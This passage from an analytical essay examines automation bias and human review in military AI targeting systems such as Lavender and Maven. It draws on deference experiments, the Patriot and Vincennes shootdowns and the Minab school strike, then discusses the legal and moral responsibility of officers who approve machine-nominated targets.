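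The survey's conditions were very different from those of the officer B.'s work. The cadets made a decision before they saw any advice, while B. began with the program's answer. They judged ten aircraft in a survey that took about 12 minutes, while he reportedly checked dozens of names a day. Nobody was tired, and no superior was asking for more targets. The cadets could also compare a wing with a picture, but there is no such guide to who belongs to an armed group. The survey measured only commission errors, so it can't show whether cadets would notice a danger that the software had failed to flag.

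Kahn and colleagues also suggest that an army's procedures may require staff to trust a program more than its accuracy warrants, which would lead to mistakes even if no individual is biased. Abraham's sources described something close to this.

Testing the effect of pressure from superiors would require a separate experiment. *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience*, a 2025 brain-imaging study, compared officer cadets with civilians who disobeyed orders for someone else's benefit. The cadets had a weaker sense of agency over their actions when they disobeyed. This is a reason to doubt that a cadet who can reject an algorithm's wrong advice in a survey would also reject it if his commander had endorsed the algorithm, although the finding doesn't show that cadets disobeyed less often, and the study didn't involve AI.

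### When people can't check the answer

Deference was far higher in an experiment that gave people nothing to check the advice against. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed participants eight aerial images one after another, each for about two-thirds of a second and marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said from memory which symbol it had carried, heard a robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The experimenters had reminded them beforehand that mistakes could kill children. The robot had said when it introduced itself that it could be wrong, and its opinions were random.

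When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their answer 58% of the time in a laboratory experiment with 135 people and 67% of the time in an online one with 423. Accuracy fell from 72% on first answers to 54% after the robot disagreed in the laboratory, and from 65% to 41% online. When the robot agreed, participants who kept their answer became about 16 percentage points more confident, although its agreement carried no information. A humanlike robot had only slightly more influence than a plain machine that displayed its verdict as text, so a targeting program would not need a face or a voice to persuade people.

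The participants had reason to defer to the robot, since they were unsure of their memory and those online rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Nobody told them how they were doing, so they had little chance to discover that the advice was worthless. An officer who never learns which of his approvals were mistaken is in a similar position. The participants did show some restraint, as they were less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse.

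Expertise reduces undue deference to machine advice but does not eliminate it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, which made the product seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when it was wrong |
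|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

According to the review, the product was simulated and these figures do not carry over directly to practice. But after a bad suggestion, even very experienced doctors were wrong more often than right in a job they did every day.

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that professional radiologists made the opposite mistake, giving AI predictions too little weight. The predictions did not improve their performance on average, but contextual information that the AI lacked did.

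Agarwal and colleagues also found that the radiologists treated the AI's prediction and their own information as independent when they were not. The same error would mislead an officer who takes a satellite picture as confirmation of a nomination. If the program is right nine times in ten, the odds that its nomination is correct are 9 to 1. An officer who thinks the picture alone makes the odds 4 to 1 may multiply the two and get 36 to 1, or 97% certainty, although the picture adds nothing if the program has already used all the relevant information in it. So an officer can give the program's nomination too little weight and still be too sure of the target when the picture seems to support it.

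### When most of the nominations are right

If Lavender was as accurate as the army's reported check suggested, an officer would have seen about nine correct names for every wrong one. People are bad at finding rare things. Researchers call this the *low-prevalence effect* and have found it in searches for weapons in bags and for abnormalities in medical scans. *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) cites an estimate that radiologists miss 20 to 40% of breast cancers at initial screening, and research that identifies rarity as one cause. *Taking prevalence effects on the road* (Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe, 2022) reports that people often missed rare hazards on the road, where a viewer gets only a brief look at a changing scene.

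One reason is that people stop searching too soon when they seldom find anything. Another is that they start to demand more evidence before calling something wrong, which even a fully attentive person may do. An invented example shows how much this higher threshold can matter. An officer reviews 1,000 names, of which 900 are correct, and forms a degree of doubt about each. Doubt follows a bell curve centred on 0 for the correct names and on 1.5 for the wrong ones, both with a standard deviation of 1. The curves overlap, so no rule can separate the names perfectly, and the officer must choose how much doubt is enough to refuse a name.

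| Rule | Wrong names caught, of 100 | Correct names refused, of 900 | Right decisions, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 0 | 0 | 900 |
| Refuse if doubt exceeds 0.75 | 77 | 204 | 773 |
| Refuse if doubt exceeds 2.21 | 24 | 12 | 912 |

The officer is equally perceptive under the last two rules. The threshold of 0.75, midway between the two curves, gives the most right decisions when half the names on the list are wrong. When only one name in ten is wrong, the threshold that does so is 2.21 (0.75 + ln(9)/1.5), because a name has to look very suspicious before it is more likely to be wrong than right. An officer who tries to be right as often as possible on such a list will therefore let through three-quarters of the errors.

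If the program improved until 99% of its names were correct, the same officer with the same aim would catch only about 1% of the errors, although only ten names in every 1,000 would be wrong. Urging him to be accurate would not help, since he already is. He would have to be told that some mistakes matter more than others. If wrongly approving a civilian is nine times as bad as wrongly refusing a fighter, the best threshold on the original list goes back to 0.75. An army that wants its reviewers to catch errors therefore has to accept that they will also refuse many correct names (204 in this example).

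Patterson and Kunar tested how people search for a rare target with the help of a fallible aid. In each of four experiments, 36 to 39 participants recruited through a university searched 300 mammograms for cancer, which was present in only 30. The aid was right about two-thirds of the time and displayed either a definite message ("Cancer Present") or a hedged one ("Cancer Likely"). In two experiments it marked only suspicious images, and in the other two it also marked the rest as clear. Participants relied on the aid too much in every version, but they missed fewer cancers when the message was definite and appeared only on suspicious images.

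Targeting software could omit all-clear messages. A message that no school or hospital is nearby may discourage an officer from looking for one, much as an all-clear discourages a search for cancer. One Israeli soldier described such a signal to the Washington Post, a green light that came on when a district seemed empty enough to bomb. Omitting these signals would not fully solve the problem, since Skitka's students missed events when their aid was silent.

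### What makes people defer less

In another flight experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that training people about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors, and that two-person crews did no better than people working alone on either kind. This suggests that an army is unlikely to fix passive approval by adding a second signature, at least if both officers are looking at the same screen.

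Telling people that the machine can be wrong has had mixed results. Patterson and Kunar cite earlier work in which people relied less on an aid when researchers described it as less accurate. But markers on a scan still drew people's attention even when researchers had told them to ignore them. Skitka's students and Holbrook's participants also knew that their machines could be wrong.

A more promising remedy is to have people decide before they see the machine's answer. Radiologists ordinarily read a mammogram unaided and then switch on the software, and Patterson and Kunar cite laboratory work in which this order led to better cancer detection than showing the mammogram and the software's output together. The cadets also answered first, which may partly explain why so few followed wrong advice. But Holbrook's participants answered first too, and most changed their answers when the robot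 disagreed. Answering first seems to help mainly when people have some evidence to support their answer. An officer using this method would read a suspect's file and record a view before learning the program's score. He would still know that the program had nominated the suspect, unless the army mixed in names the program had not nominated.

Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review which found that the best designs make people question the machine's output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust. A panel listing the reasons for a suspect's score could therefore make an officer more comfortable with the score without giving him any way to test it.

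Research with military participants is still scarce. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 American cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser in a simulated command centre. They then had to decide how many soldiers and how many civilians to sacrifice in a war scenario. The adviser first recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians, and 30 of the 62 cadets changed their answer. The robot and the human were about equally persuasive. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 cadets changed their answer again, 16 of them back to their original choice.

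This dilemma had no factually correct answer, so the changes are not evidence of automation bias. They do suggest that even after months of working with an adviser, cadets can abandon its recommendation once they hear the other side. Tossell and colleagues recommend that such systems present competing considerations together. For a nomination, that could mean showing the reasons to believe a man is a fighter next to the reasons to doubt it. The experiment did not test that arrangement, and every cadet received the two recommendations in the same order. Some may have changed their answers simply because they were asked to think again.

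## Whether human review has caught errors in other operations

No mistake in these experiments could kill anyone. Accident investigations show how people used a machine's output when mistakes could be fatal, but accidents are a biased sample because they exclude the errors people caught. Suppose one army's software makes 1,000 wrong nominations and its reviewers catch 950, while another's makes 100 and its reviewers catch 50. Each army then strikes 50 wrong targets. An investigator who sees only those strikes will find 50 failed reviews in each army, and can't tell which reviewers catch 95% of errors and which catch half.

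Armies seldom publish the errors that reviewers caught. Cox, the former military lawyer, recalled that his concerns had stopped several strikes, but he provided no records that others could check. Accident reports are far more detailed and can reconstruct minute by minute what a screen displayed and how the crew interpreted it. They provide good evidence of how review fails but almost none of how often it does.

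### The Patriot shootings of 2003

*Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) uses official reviews to study several disasters involving automated air defences. In two of them, during the invasion of Iraq, the American Patriot missile system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18. The Patriot's software classifies each object its radar detects as an aircraft or one of several kinds of missile, based on the object's flight profile and where it came from.

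The software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but got no answer. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire. A 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training made the decision, and the crew fired.

British investigators found that the software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just the threat from Iraq. They also noted that the army trained crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the friend-or-foe query had performed poorly in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed the problem.

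So the crew checked the software's verdict, but with a test that friendly aircraft could easily fail. As a hypothetical example, suppose 990 of every 1,000 aircraft are friendly, and one friendly aircraft in ten doesn't answer the query. Then 99 friendly aircraft stay silent, along with all ten hostile ones, so a silent aircraft is friendly 91% of the time. The software's verdict should shift these odds, but how far depends on how often it mistakes friendly aircraft for missiles. According to Bode and Watts, the US Army knew that the classification was unreliable, but treated this as a software problem instead of explaining it to the crews.

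Sharkey uses the Patriot as an example of Level 4, where people can only veto an attack, and according to some of Bode and Watts's sources, the system could fire by itself in automatic mode. But in the British account of the Tornado shootdown, the crew decided to engage and launched the missile, so the case is more relevant to Level 3, where people must approve an attack, than Sharkey's example suggests.

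The Patriot is unusual in having a published error rate. Two of its 11 engagements during the invasion (18%) hit friendly aircraft, a rate the US Army called unacceptable. With so few engagements, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 52%. The rate also leaves out any false alarms that crews recognised. A reporter embedded with the Patriot batteries described screens showing incoming missiles that did not exist, and the crews presumably did not fire at some of these.

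After the shootings, Patriot crews had to get specific authorisation from an air force authority outside the battery before firing. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who has long worked on the Patriot for the US Army, says this took the system "out of the fight", because ballistic missiles arrive too quickly for such a check. An officer reviewing a suspected rocket store would usually have time for one.

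### What the crew of the Vincennes saw

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's new combat system, Aegis, tracked aircraft and ships and controlled the weapons. Some writers treat the disaster as a case of algorithm aversion. Aegis correctly showed the airliner climbing, but the crew told the captain, Will Rogers, that it was descending.

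But the crew do not seem to have seen the correct reading and rejected it. Aegis first labelled the airliner as track 4474, then automatically changed its number to 4131 and gave 4474 to an American navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier. Rogers did not know about the change. Anyone who looked up 4474 would have got the altitude of the navy aircraft, which was descending. Bode and Watts think this probably explains the false report. The Pentagon's investigation found that a more senior officer responsible for air defence could have caught the mistake by checking his own display, but he did not look.

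Aegis never identified the aircraft as civilian either. The investigators concluded that the system had performed as designed and could not determine aircraft types, which required human judgement. The ship's crew decided that the aircraft was an Iranian F-14 fighter. The Vincennes was in a gun battle with Iranian boats, the aircraft had taken off from an airport that the military also used, and nobody on the aircraft answered the ship's warnings. That silence was weak evidence, since an airliner's pilot might well not be monitoring those channels, and later reports suggest that this one was not.

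The crew had four minutes between the airliner's appearance on radar and the decision to fire. The investigators cited this and said that combat stress had probably contributed significantly. Rogers also had reason to fear waiting too long. The year before, the captain of another American ship, USS Stark, had tracked an Iraqi jet for an hour without engaging it, and the jet's missiles killed 37 of his sailors. The navy then gave its captains more freedom to fire first.

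Another American crew, on the frigate USS Sides, made the right decision with the same radar data, which it received through a link with the Vincennes. The Sides's captain held his fire because the aircraft "simply had not behaved like a combat aircraft", and his specialists recognised its commercial transponder code at almost the moment the Vincennes fired. The Sides did not have Aegis, but the comparison can't show whether the system made the Vincennes crew's job harder. Bode and Watts place only the Vincennes and a different frigate in the gun battle, so the fighting could also explain why the two crews decided differently.

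The navy spent seven years on research after the disaster and redesigned the Aegis displays. Teaching the crew to trust the system would not have helped someone who was reading the altitude of the wrong aircraft, though it might have been enough if the only problem had been that the crew distrusted correct data.

### How automation shrinks the operator's job

Bode and Watts also catalogued 28 air-defence systems and found that designers had moved more and more tasks from people to machines over successive upgrades. Operators went from actively controlling the systems to passively supervising them, a role Bode and Watts describe as minimal but impossibly complex. In automatic mode, several short-range systems take about six seconds from detecting a target to engaging it, which is too little time for anyone to deliberate.

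Automation can make the operator's job harder even when there is more time. Classifying every aircraft by hand teaches an operator what normal traffic looks like. An operator who only supervises gets less of this practice but still has to step in when the software fails, which tends to happen in the most unusual cases. Between its two wars with Iraq, the US Army became so confident in the Patriot's automatic mode that it reduced its crews' experience and training, although running the system in that mode required more expertise.

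A second approver doesn't help if the first can go ahead without an answer. On 8 January 2020 an Iranian air-defence crew shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 over Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. An Iranian commander said that the crew had repeatedly received warnings over the network of incoming cruise missiles. The operator tried to ask his superiors for permission to fire, but jamming or heavy traffic blocked the message. He had about ten seconds, and he fired. He should have recognised the aircraft as an airliner from its speed, altitude and position in a civilian flight corridor. The commander had an interest in blaming one operator, but if his account is right, the procedure included an approval step that didn't stop the operator from firing when communications failed.

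Bode and Watts argue that blaming "human error" distracts from how the technology makes such errors likely. The Patriot case fits this argument well, because the crew lacked information that the army had. They also argue that decades of such practice have led armies to accept a minimal human role as appropriate. The catalogue supports the claim that the role has shrunk, but is weaker evidence of what armies think is appropriate. The new authorisation rule for the Patriot and the redesign of the Aegis displays suggest that disasters can still prompt some rethinking.

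Technology can also give the operator better evidence. The French manufacturer Thales says that an infrared camera on its Crotale system lets an operator tell a dangerous aircraft from a toy drone, something the operator cannot do from the radar display alone. Thales is selling the system, but a camera would give the operator a way to check the radar.

### Maven before the war with Iran

The same problem arises when the Maven Smart System is used in attacks on ground targets. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, describes an early case from October 2019, when American special forces raided the home of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of the surveillance was focused on the compound. Maven detected a vehicle nearby that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack.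 Helicopters killed two of the men inside and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers driving home from an olive press.

Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but someone still had to judge whether it was a threat. Shabibi does not report what the commander knew about it or how long he took to decide. The US military rejected Barakat's claim that it had harmed civilians. It opened a second review after an investigation by the American broadcaster NPR, but never released the results. When software finds something that every human observer missed, as in the raid that Kraus describes, nobody else has been watching the object and could say where it came from, even though the detection may look like a clear success.

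Shabibi argues that no evidence shows Maven reduced harm to civilians or made targeting more accurate. The headline's claim that deaths rose when the military introduced AI doesn't show that AI caused the rise, because an army may adopt new software at the same time as it starts to bomb more heavily.

### Maven in the war with Iran

According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, by 2026 Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into a single picture of the battlefield. It also identified which unit was best placed to strike a target and proposed a plan of attack and munitions. Part of the software relied on Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, according to an NBC News report quoted in Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026).

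The war began on 28 February with hundreds of American and Israeli strikes in one morning, according to Human Rights Watch (2026). Maven could prepare lists of proposed targets in minutes, compared with hours in earlier conflicts, according to a Bloomberg investigation summarised in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). That figure covers the time taken to prepare a list, not any time spent reviewing each target.

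### The school in Minab

One of that morning's strikes hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, according to *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026). Iranian state media put the toll at 182. The school stands beside an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) compound, and its building used to be part of the compound.

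Within two weeks, American investigators reached a preliminary finding that US forces had hit the school through a targeting mistake while attacking the base, according to a New York Times report quoted by Common Dreams. Sources told Reuters that the officials who prepared the target packages appeared to have used out-of-date intelligence (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). An official quoted by KEYT, an American television station, said the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps.

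In findings published in September, the UN mission concluded that the United States had aimed at the school building, and rejected the idea that a missile meant for the base had gone astray (Anzalone 2026, *UN Report*). So the error came before the launch, and a more accurate missile would not have prevented it. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime. It called the failure to identify the school "beyond mere negligence" because, in its view, the United States knew of a substantial risk that the building was civilian and acted recklessly.

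The mission had limited evidence about what American staff knew. According to Shalev, it wrote to Washington three times and got no reply, so it had to infer the staff's state of mind. "Reasonable grounds" is also a lower standard than a criminal court would apply. But the conclusion that nobody properly verified the target agrees with what has leaked from the American investigation.

Reports differ on why the United States targeted the building. Leaked accounts attribute this to an old record that still listed it as military. According to AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026), the UN report says the United States had intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was there. Both may be true, but the reason affects how to judge the review. Staff could have checked an old record weeks before the war. A tip about a commander may have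 arrived that morning and left them little time, although they could still have checked whether the building was a school.

### What a reviewer could have found

Public sources contained strong clues that the building was a school. It had separate entrances by early 2016, and an outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017, according to a Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The school also had its own website. Admiral Cooper, who directed the American campaign, told Congress that the investigation was complex because the school was on an active cruise missile base. That location might explain why someone scanning the whole compound saw only a base, but it is a weaker excuse for someone aiming at this particular building.

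The military may have been able to learn that the site was a school without using the internet. The Decoder, a technology news outlet, reported that the military had missed a note saying so. The article, which draws on Los Angeles Times reporting, also describes flaws in the database that holds such records and delays in moving to a new one.

A useful check could have been short. If staff spent five minutes comparing each of 1,000 planned targets with recent images and a public map, the work would take about 83 hours, or one twelve-hour shift for seven people. It would use evidence from outside the target database, though it would not catch every error, since maps can be wrong and a military building can look civilian. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want software to make this comparison automatically and refer anomalies to a person.

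### What is still unknown about Maven's part

In March, sources told Albergotti that people, not AI, were to blame. The later Bloomberg investigation attributes a larger role to Maven. People involved in the internal review told Bloomberg that military records still labelled the school as an IRGC facility, and that Maven then recommended it as one of the sites to attack on the first day. They said some staff at US Central Command had trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Civilian-harm specialists did not assess the site before the strike, and Bloomberg linked this partly to staff cuts.

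These accounts are consistent if people failed to update the record, Maven recommended the target based on that outdated record, and other people approved it. In that case, Maven did not misidentify anything in an image, so its published accuracy at recognising objects, which Air Force Times says falls below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility, has little bearing on Minab. An officer who trusted the recommendation may have thought that the software had confirmed the record, when it had only copied it.

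The claim of excessive confidence comes from anonymous sources. If true, it would make Minab a real example of automation bias, but it wouldn't establish what would have happened without Maven. An analyst with a paper list and the same database could also have nominated the school, just as the CIA nominated the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Crootof calls Minab "yet another preventable tragedy—with an AI twist", and compares it with American strikes that killed at least 42 people at an Afghan medical facility in 2015 and ten Afghan civilians in 2021. The software's speed may have contributed by leaving less time for review or by producing more targets than the staff could examine, but nobody has published the figures needed to test this.

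It is also unclear how Maven arrived at the recommendation. It may have scored the site by combining several kinds of data, or merely pulled it from a list of known IRGC buildings. It is not publicly known whether the screen displayed the age of the record, who approved the target, or how long that person looked at it. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, but this was his own assessment. Even if he is right, that person may have approved the target passively, without examining the evidence.

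The Pentagon probably knows much of this already. Investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April, according to KEYT, but in July a Pentagon official told Reuters that the investigation was still going on. In October Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to hold back the results until after the November midterm elections. More than 120 members of Congress had asked in March whether the military used Maven to identify the school as a target and, if so, "did a human verify the accuracy of this target?" As of 23 October the Pentagon had not published the findings or set a date to do so.

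## Who is responsible when the approver only passes on a recommendation

If the Pentagon names the person who approved the strike on the school in Minab, people will still disagree about whether that person deserves the blame. Blame can mean that the person acted wrongly, that a court could convict them, or that their government owes the victims something, and approving the strike affects each of these differently.

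### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap is a harm for which it would be unfair to hold any person responsible, because a machine's part in it was too large. The philosopher Andreas Matthias gave the problem its name in 2004. He argued that machines that learn can end up following rules that nobody wrote and nobody could have predicted. In 2007 another philosopher, Robert Sparrow, applied the idea to weapons. Their arguments fit together like this:

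1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for a killing only if they could have foreseen it and had enough control to prevent it.
2. When a learning machine chooses the target, no designer, commander or operator can foresee or control that choice.
3. So if the machine chooses a civilian, it is unfair to hold any person responsible.
4. It makes no sense to hold the machine responsible, because nobody can punish it.
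5. An army may fight only if there is someone it would be fair to hold responsible for wrongful civilian deaths.
6. So armies should not use such machines.

Both philosophers had in mind machines that act by themselves. Step 2 is about both control and foresight. It seems false when an officer must approve each nomination, because he could have prevented the strike by refusing. But that shows only that he had control, not that he could foresee the outcome. An officer who sees a name and a score can foresee that some of his approvals will be wrong, but not which ones.

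Step 2 is still false if the approver had the file and enough time, since he could have found the mistake. If his superiors gave him 20 seconds and nothing to read, step 2 may be true of him, but it is false of his superiors, because they could foresee that officers working this way would pass errors along and could have ordered a longer review. Somebody is therefore to blame in both cases.

There may be nobody to blame when everyone has been careful. Suppose an officer spends an hour on a nomination and finds an informant's report that supports it, but the informant was lying. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller argues that soldiers have always made honest mistakes like this, and that machines create a problem only if they widen the existing gap in accountability. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, replies that nobody should accept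 that gap as inevitable. She also doubts that anyone can compare human errors with machine errors when the two are so mixed. A wrong name on Lavender's list might result from loose training data, a lowered threshold, a borrowed phone and a hurried review. Some of the people involved may still be responsible, even if each can say that their own part was small.

### Feeling too little responsibility and taking too much blame

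Mary Cummings warned in 2004 that an interface can act as a *moral buffer*, distancing users from the consequences of their actions so that they can feel the machine made the decision. She drew on Stanley Milgram's experiments of the 1960s, in which participants believed they were giving a stranger electric shocks. In the best-known version, 26 of 40 participants went up to the maximum shock. When participants only did a supporting task while someone else pressed the switch, 37 of 40 continued to the maximum. These experiments support her warning only by analogy, because no participant was taking advice from a machine.

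The anthropologist Madeleine Elish described a different failure, which she called the *moral crumple zone*. A person with little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the organisation behind it. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

An officer can feel too little responsibility before a strike and take too much blame after it. Making him feel more responsible may also increase the blame he takes. For example, an army could show him the target's photograph and have him sign a statement of personal responsibility. If he still had 20 seconds to decide and no access to the evidence, he would feel worse and be easier to blame, but he would catch few additional errors.

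One officer who had used Lavender said that "the machine did it coldly" and that this made it easier, a remark the Guardian used in its headline. It fits the moral buffer well, because he attributed to the machine strikes that people had approved. Agenjo, in *Lavender Unveiled*, quotes a similar comment from the same investigation, that "everything was statistical, everything was neat". But the officer also said that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. He may have felt relieved that grief was not choosing the targets, which is a respectable reason to want a machine's help. His remark describes a feeling and doesn't establish that he checked less carefully because of it.

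The idea of a moral crumple zone fits this analyst less well so far, because he spoke anonymously and the officers described a procedure that their superiors had authorised. It could fit him better if the army responded to a proven mistake by pointing out that its rules require an analyst to examine every target and that he had not done so.

Experiments on blame mostly concern driving and medicine. Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) asked people about hypothetical cases in which a car controlled jointly by a person and a machine killed a pedestrian. When only one of the two made an error, participants blamed that one more. When both did, they blamed the machine less. If an officer approves a wrong nomination, both the officer and the software have made an error, so the public may blame the officer more than the software.

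Kevin Tobia and colleagues (2021) gave 2,000 American adults a story about a doctor whose treatment harmed a patient after an AI system had given advice. When the system had recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor less liable for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it had recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice did not similarly reduce the liability they assigned. If officers expect their superiors to think the same way, approving a routine target nomination is the safer choice for their careers. The experiment did not involve soldiers or measure how responsible people felt for their own decisions.

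### Extending a person's will or replacing it

Nathan Wood (2026) thinks responsibility depends on whether a machine extends a person's will or takes its place. One of his examples of a *will-extending* system is a thermostat. He sets his office to 72°F, and the thermostat adjusts the heating without further input from him. If the room is too cold for a visitor with a medical condition, the thermostat is still under his control, and he is at fault for not thinking of the visitor.

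Wood's military example is an anti-tank weapon that can't reliably distinguish tanks from heavy farm machinery. A soldier who knows this might send it out only at night, when farmers are unlikely to be in the fields. If it hits a bulldozer anyway, the soldier extended his will to destroy tanks while knowing that a civilian might die. Wood therefore counts the weapon as under human control even though nobody supervised it.

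A *will-offloading* system gives an answer, and the person then goes along with it. Wood treats decision-support systems as the typical case, although he allows that good design and training can prevent the problem. He says that people who simply defer stop acting as moral agents and become "cogs in a machine". So an unsupervised autonomous weapon may leave responsibility clearer than a program that needs a person to approve every target it nominates.

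Wood considers the objection that a senior officer who sets a program's parameters and tells his staff to act on its output is doing much the same as someone who launches an autonomous weapon. He answers that the person launching the weapon has to think through the whole attack beforehand, whereas with decision support the machine supplies the decision and people get involved only afterwards. That is true of B., the officer who felt like a stamp of approval, but not of his superiors, who reportedly knew an error rate, chose the threshold and told officers how much to check. Even if Lavender replaced B.'s judgment, his superiors could have been using it to carry out their own intentions.

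Wood's account also doesn't excuse B. as fully as the phrase "cogs in a machine" suggests. Wood says elsewhere that a man who fires blindly into the air still controls his gun and is grossly negligent. By the same reasoning, an officer who approves names without looking still controls his approvals, and he is to blame for not looking if he could have.

### The duty to verify a target

Legally, what the officer did to check the target matters more than what he felt. The rule of precautions is in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. It requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is military. Israel has not joined the treaty, but according to Just Security, the treaty's rules on the conduct of hostilities generally reflect customary law, which binds states whether or not they have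 joined.

Doing "everything feasible" to verify a target requires less than doing everything possible. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, explains that armies may take into account military disadvantages such as delay, extra staff or targets that escape. On his reading, a check is feasible when its humanitarian benefits outweigh those disadvantages. Such weighing is unusual in the law of war. An army can't, for example, justify deliberately attacking civilian buildings by arguing that sparing them would put it at too great a disadvantage.

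The reported figures for Lavender allow a rough estimate of how much work it would have taken to remove wrongly listed people. Reviewing 37,000 names for three minutes each takes 1,850 hours. If 3,700 of the names were wrong and the review caught one in five of them, it would remove 740 people, or one for every 2.5 hours of work. An hour-long review of each name that caught half the errors would remove 1,850 people, or one for every 20 hours. The catch rates are invented, and the estimate leaves out delays and the real militants whom reviewers would reject by mistake. Still, an army with enough staff would struggle to argue that 2.5 hours was too much work to take one wrongly listed person off a kill list.

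Wolf argues that the duty applies at every stage where a mistake could endanger a civilian. Someone first decides which group the army may attack, how to recognise its members and which features to look for. The program and its reviewer then classify each person, and finally someone finds him. A commander can therefore breach the duty before the reviewer sees any names. As a first precaution, Wolf suggests measuring how often the program's chosen features wrongly mark civilians, because without that figure nobody can tell how many lives a further check would save. In his example, halving the error rate does much more good when two in ten nominations are wrong than when one in 100 is.

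It is less clear whether the duty falls on someone like B., because Article 57 binds those who "plan or decide". If his approval settled that a man was a target, it is natural to say that he helped to decide. He might reply that he only passed the name on, and that the commander who ordered the strike made the decision. In that case the commander had to verify the target, and could not treat B.'s approval as verification if he knew that B. had only listened for a male voice. Andersin (2025), in *The Use of the ‘Lavender’ in Gaza and the Law of Targeting*, concludes that commanders need to understand such systems better and that somebody has to take enough time to check the accuracy of the targets the systems generate.

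### What a war crime requires

Failing to verify a target breaches the law of war, but the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, does not list it as a war crime. The closest listed crime is intentionally directing an attack against civilians. Article 30 of the statute normally requires both intent and knowledge. Knowledge means being aware of a relevant fact or that a result will follow "in the ordinary course of events".

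An officer who believes the man on his screen is a militant intends to attack a militant. Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, say the question is then whether relying on faulty software was a reasonable mistake. But under the statute, a mistake of fact excuses the officer whenever it means he lacked the required state of mind. Even an unreasonable mistake can excuse him if the judges believe it was honest.

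An approver can be morally responsible for a strike without being criminally liable for it. In *Autonomous cyber capabilities and individual criminal responsibility for war crimes*, Jain (2021) describes this legal gap as covering "a human relying on an algorithm" as well as an algorithm that acts by itself, since in neither case does anyone have the guilty mind that the crime requires. That is too broad as a general rule, because an officer who recognises a civilian and approves the strike anyway does have a guilty mind. But it fits an approver who acts in good faith. The same gap can arise without AI. After the American strike on an Afghan hospital in 2015, the US military disciplined 16 people but charged nobody with a crime, because its investigators found that the attack had been unintentional.

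### Is accepting a 10% error rate reckless?

A reckless person is aware of a substantial and unjustified risk and takes it anyway. European lawyers use a related term, *dolus eventualis*, for foreseeing a possible harm and accepting it. Whether either is enough to convict depends on the court. In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held, in the case of General Stanislav Galić, that "wilfully" attacking civilians includes attacking them recklessly. It was interpreting the crime as defined in Additional Protocol I, which also requires proof that the attack killed or seriously injured someone. Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) points out that the Rome Statute's version prohibits the conduct itself.

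Commentators disagree about the International Criminal Court's 2014 judgment against Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader. According to Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025), the court confirmed that Article 30 excludes both recklessness and dolus eventualis. Scharf and Bazzy find more flexibility in the judgment. The judges convicted Katanga as an accessory to crimes his allies committed in an attack on the village of Bogoro, because he had knowingly helped make the attack possible, for example by supplying weapons. Scharf and Bazzy would apply similar reasoning to commanders, operators and programmers who contribute to a targeting system they know is likely to cause unlawful harm.

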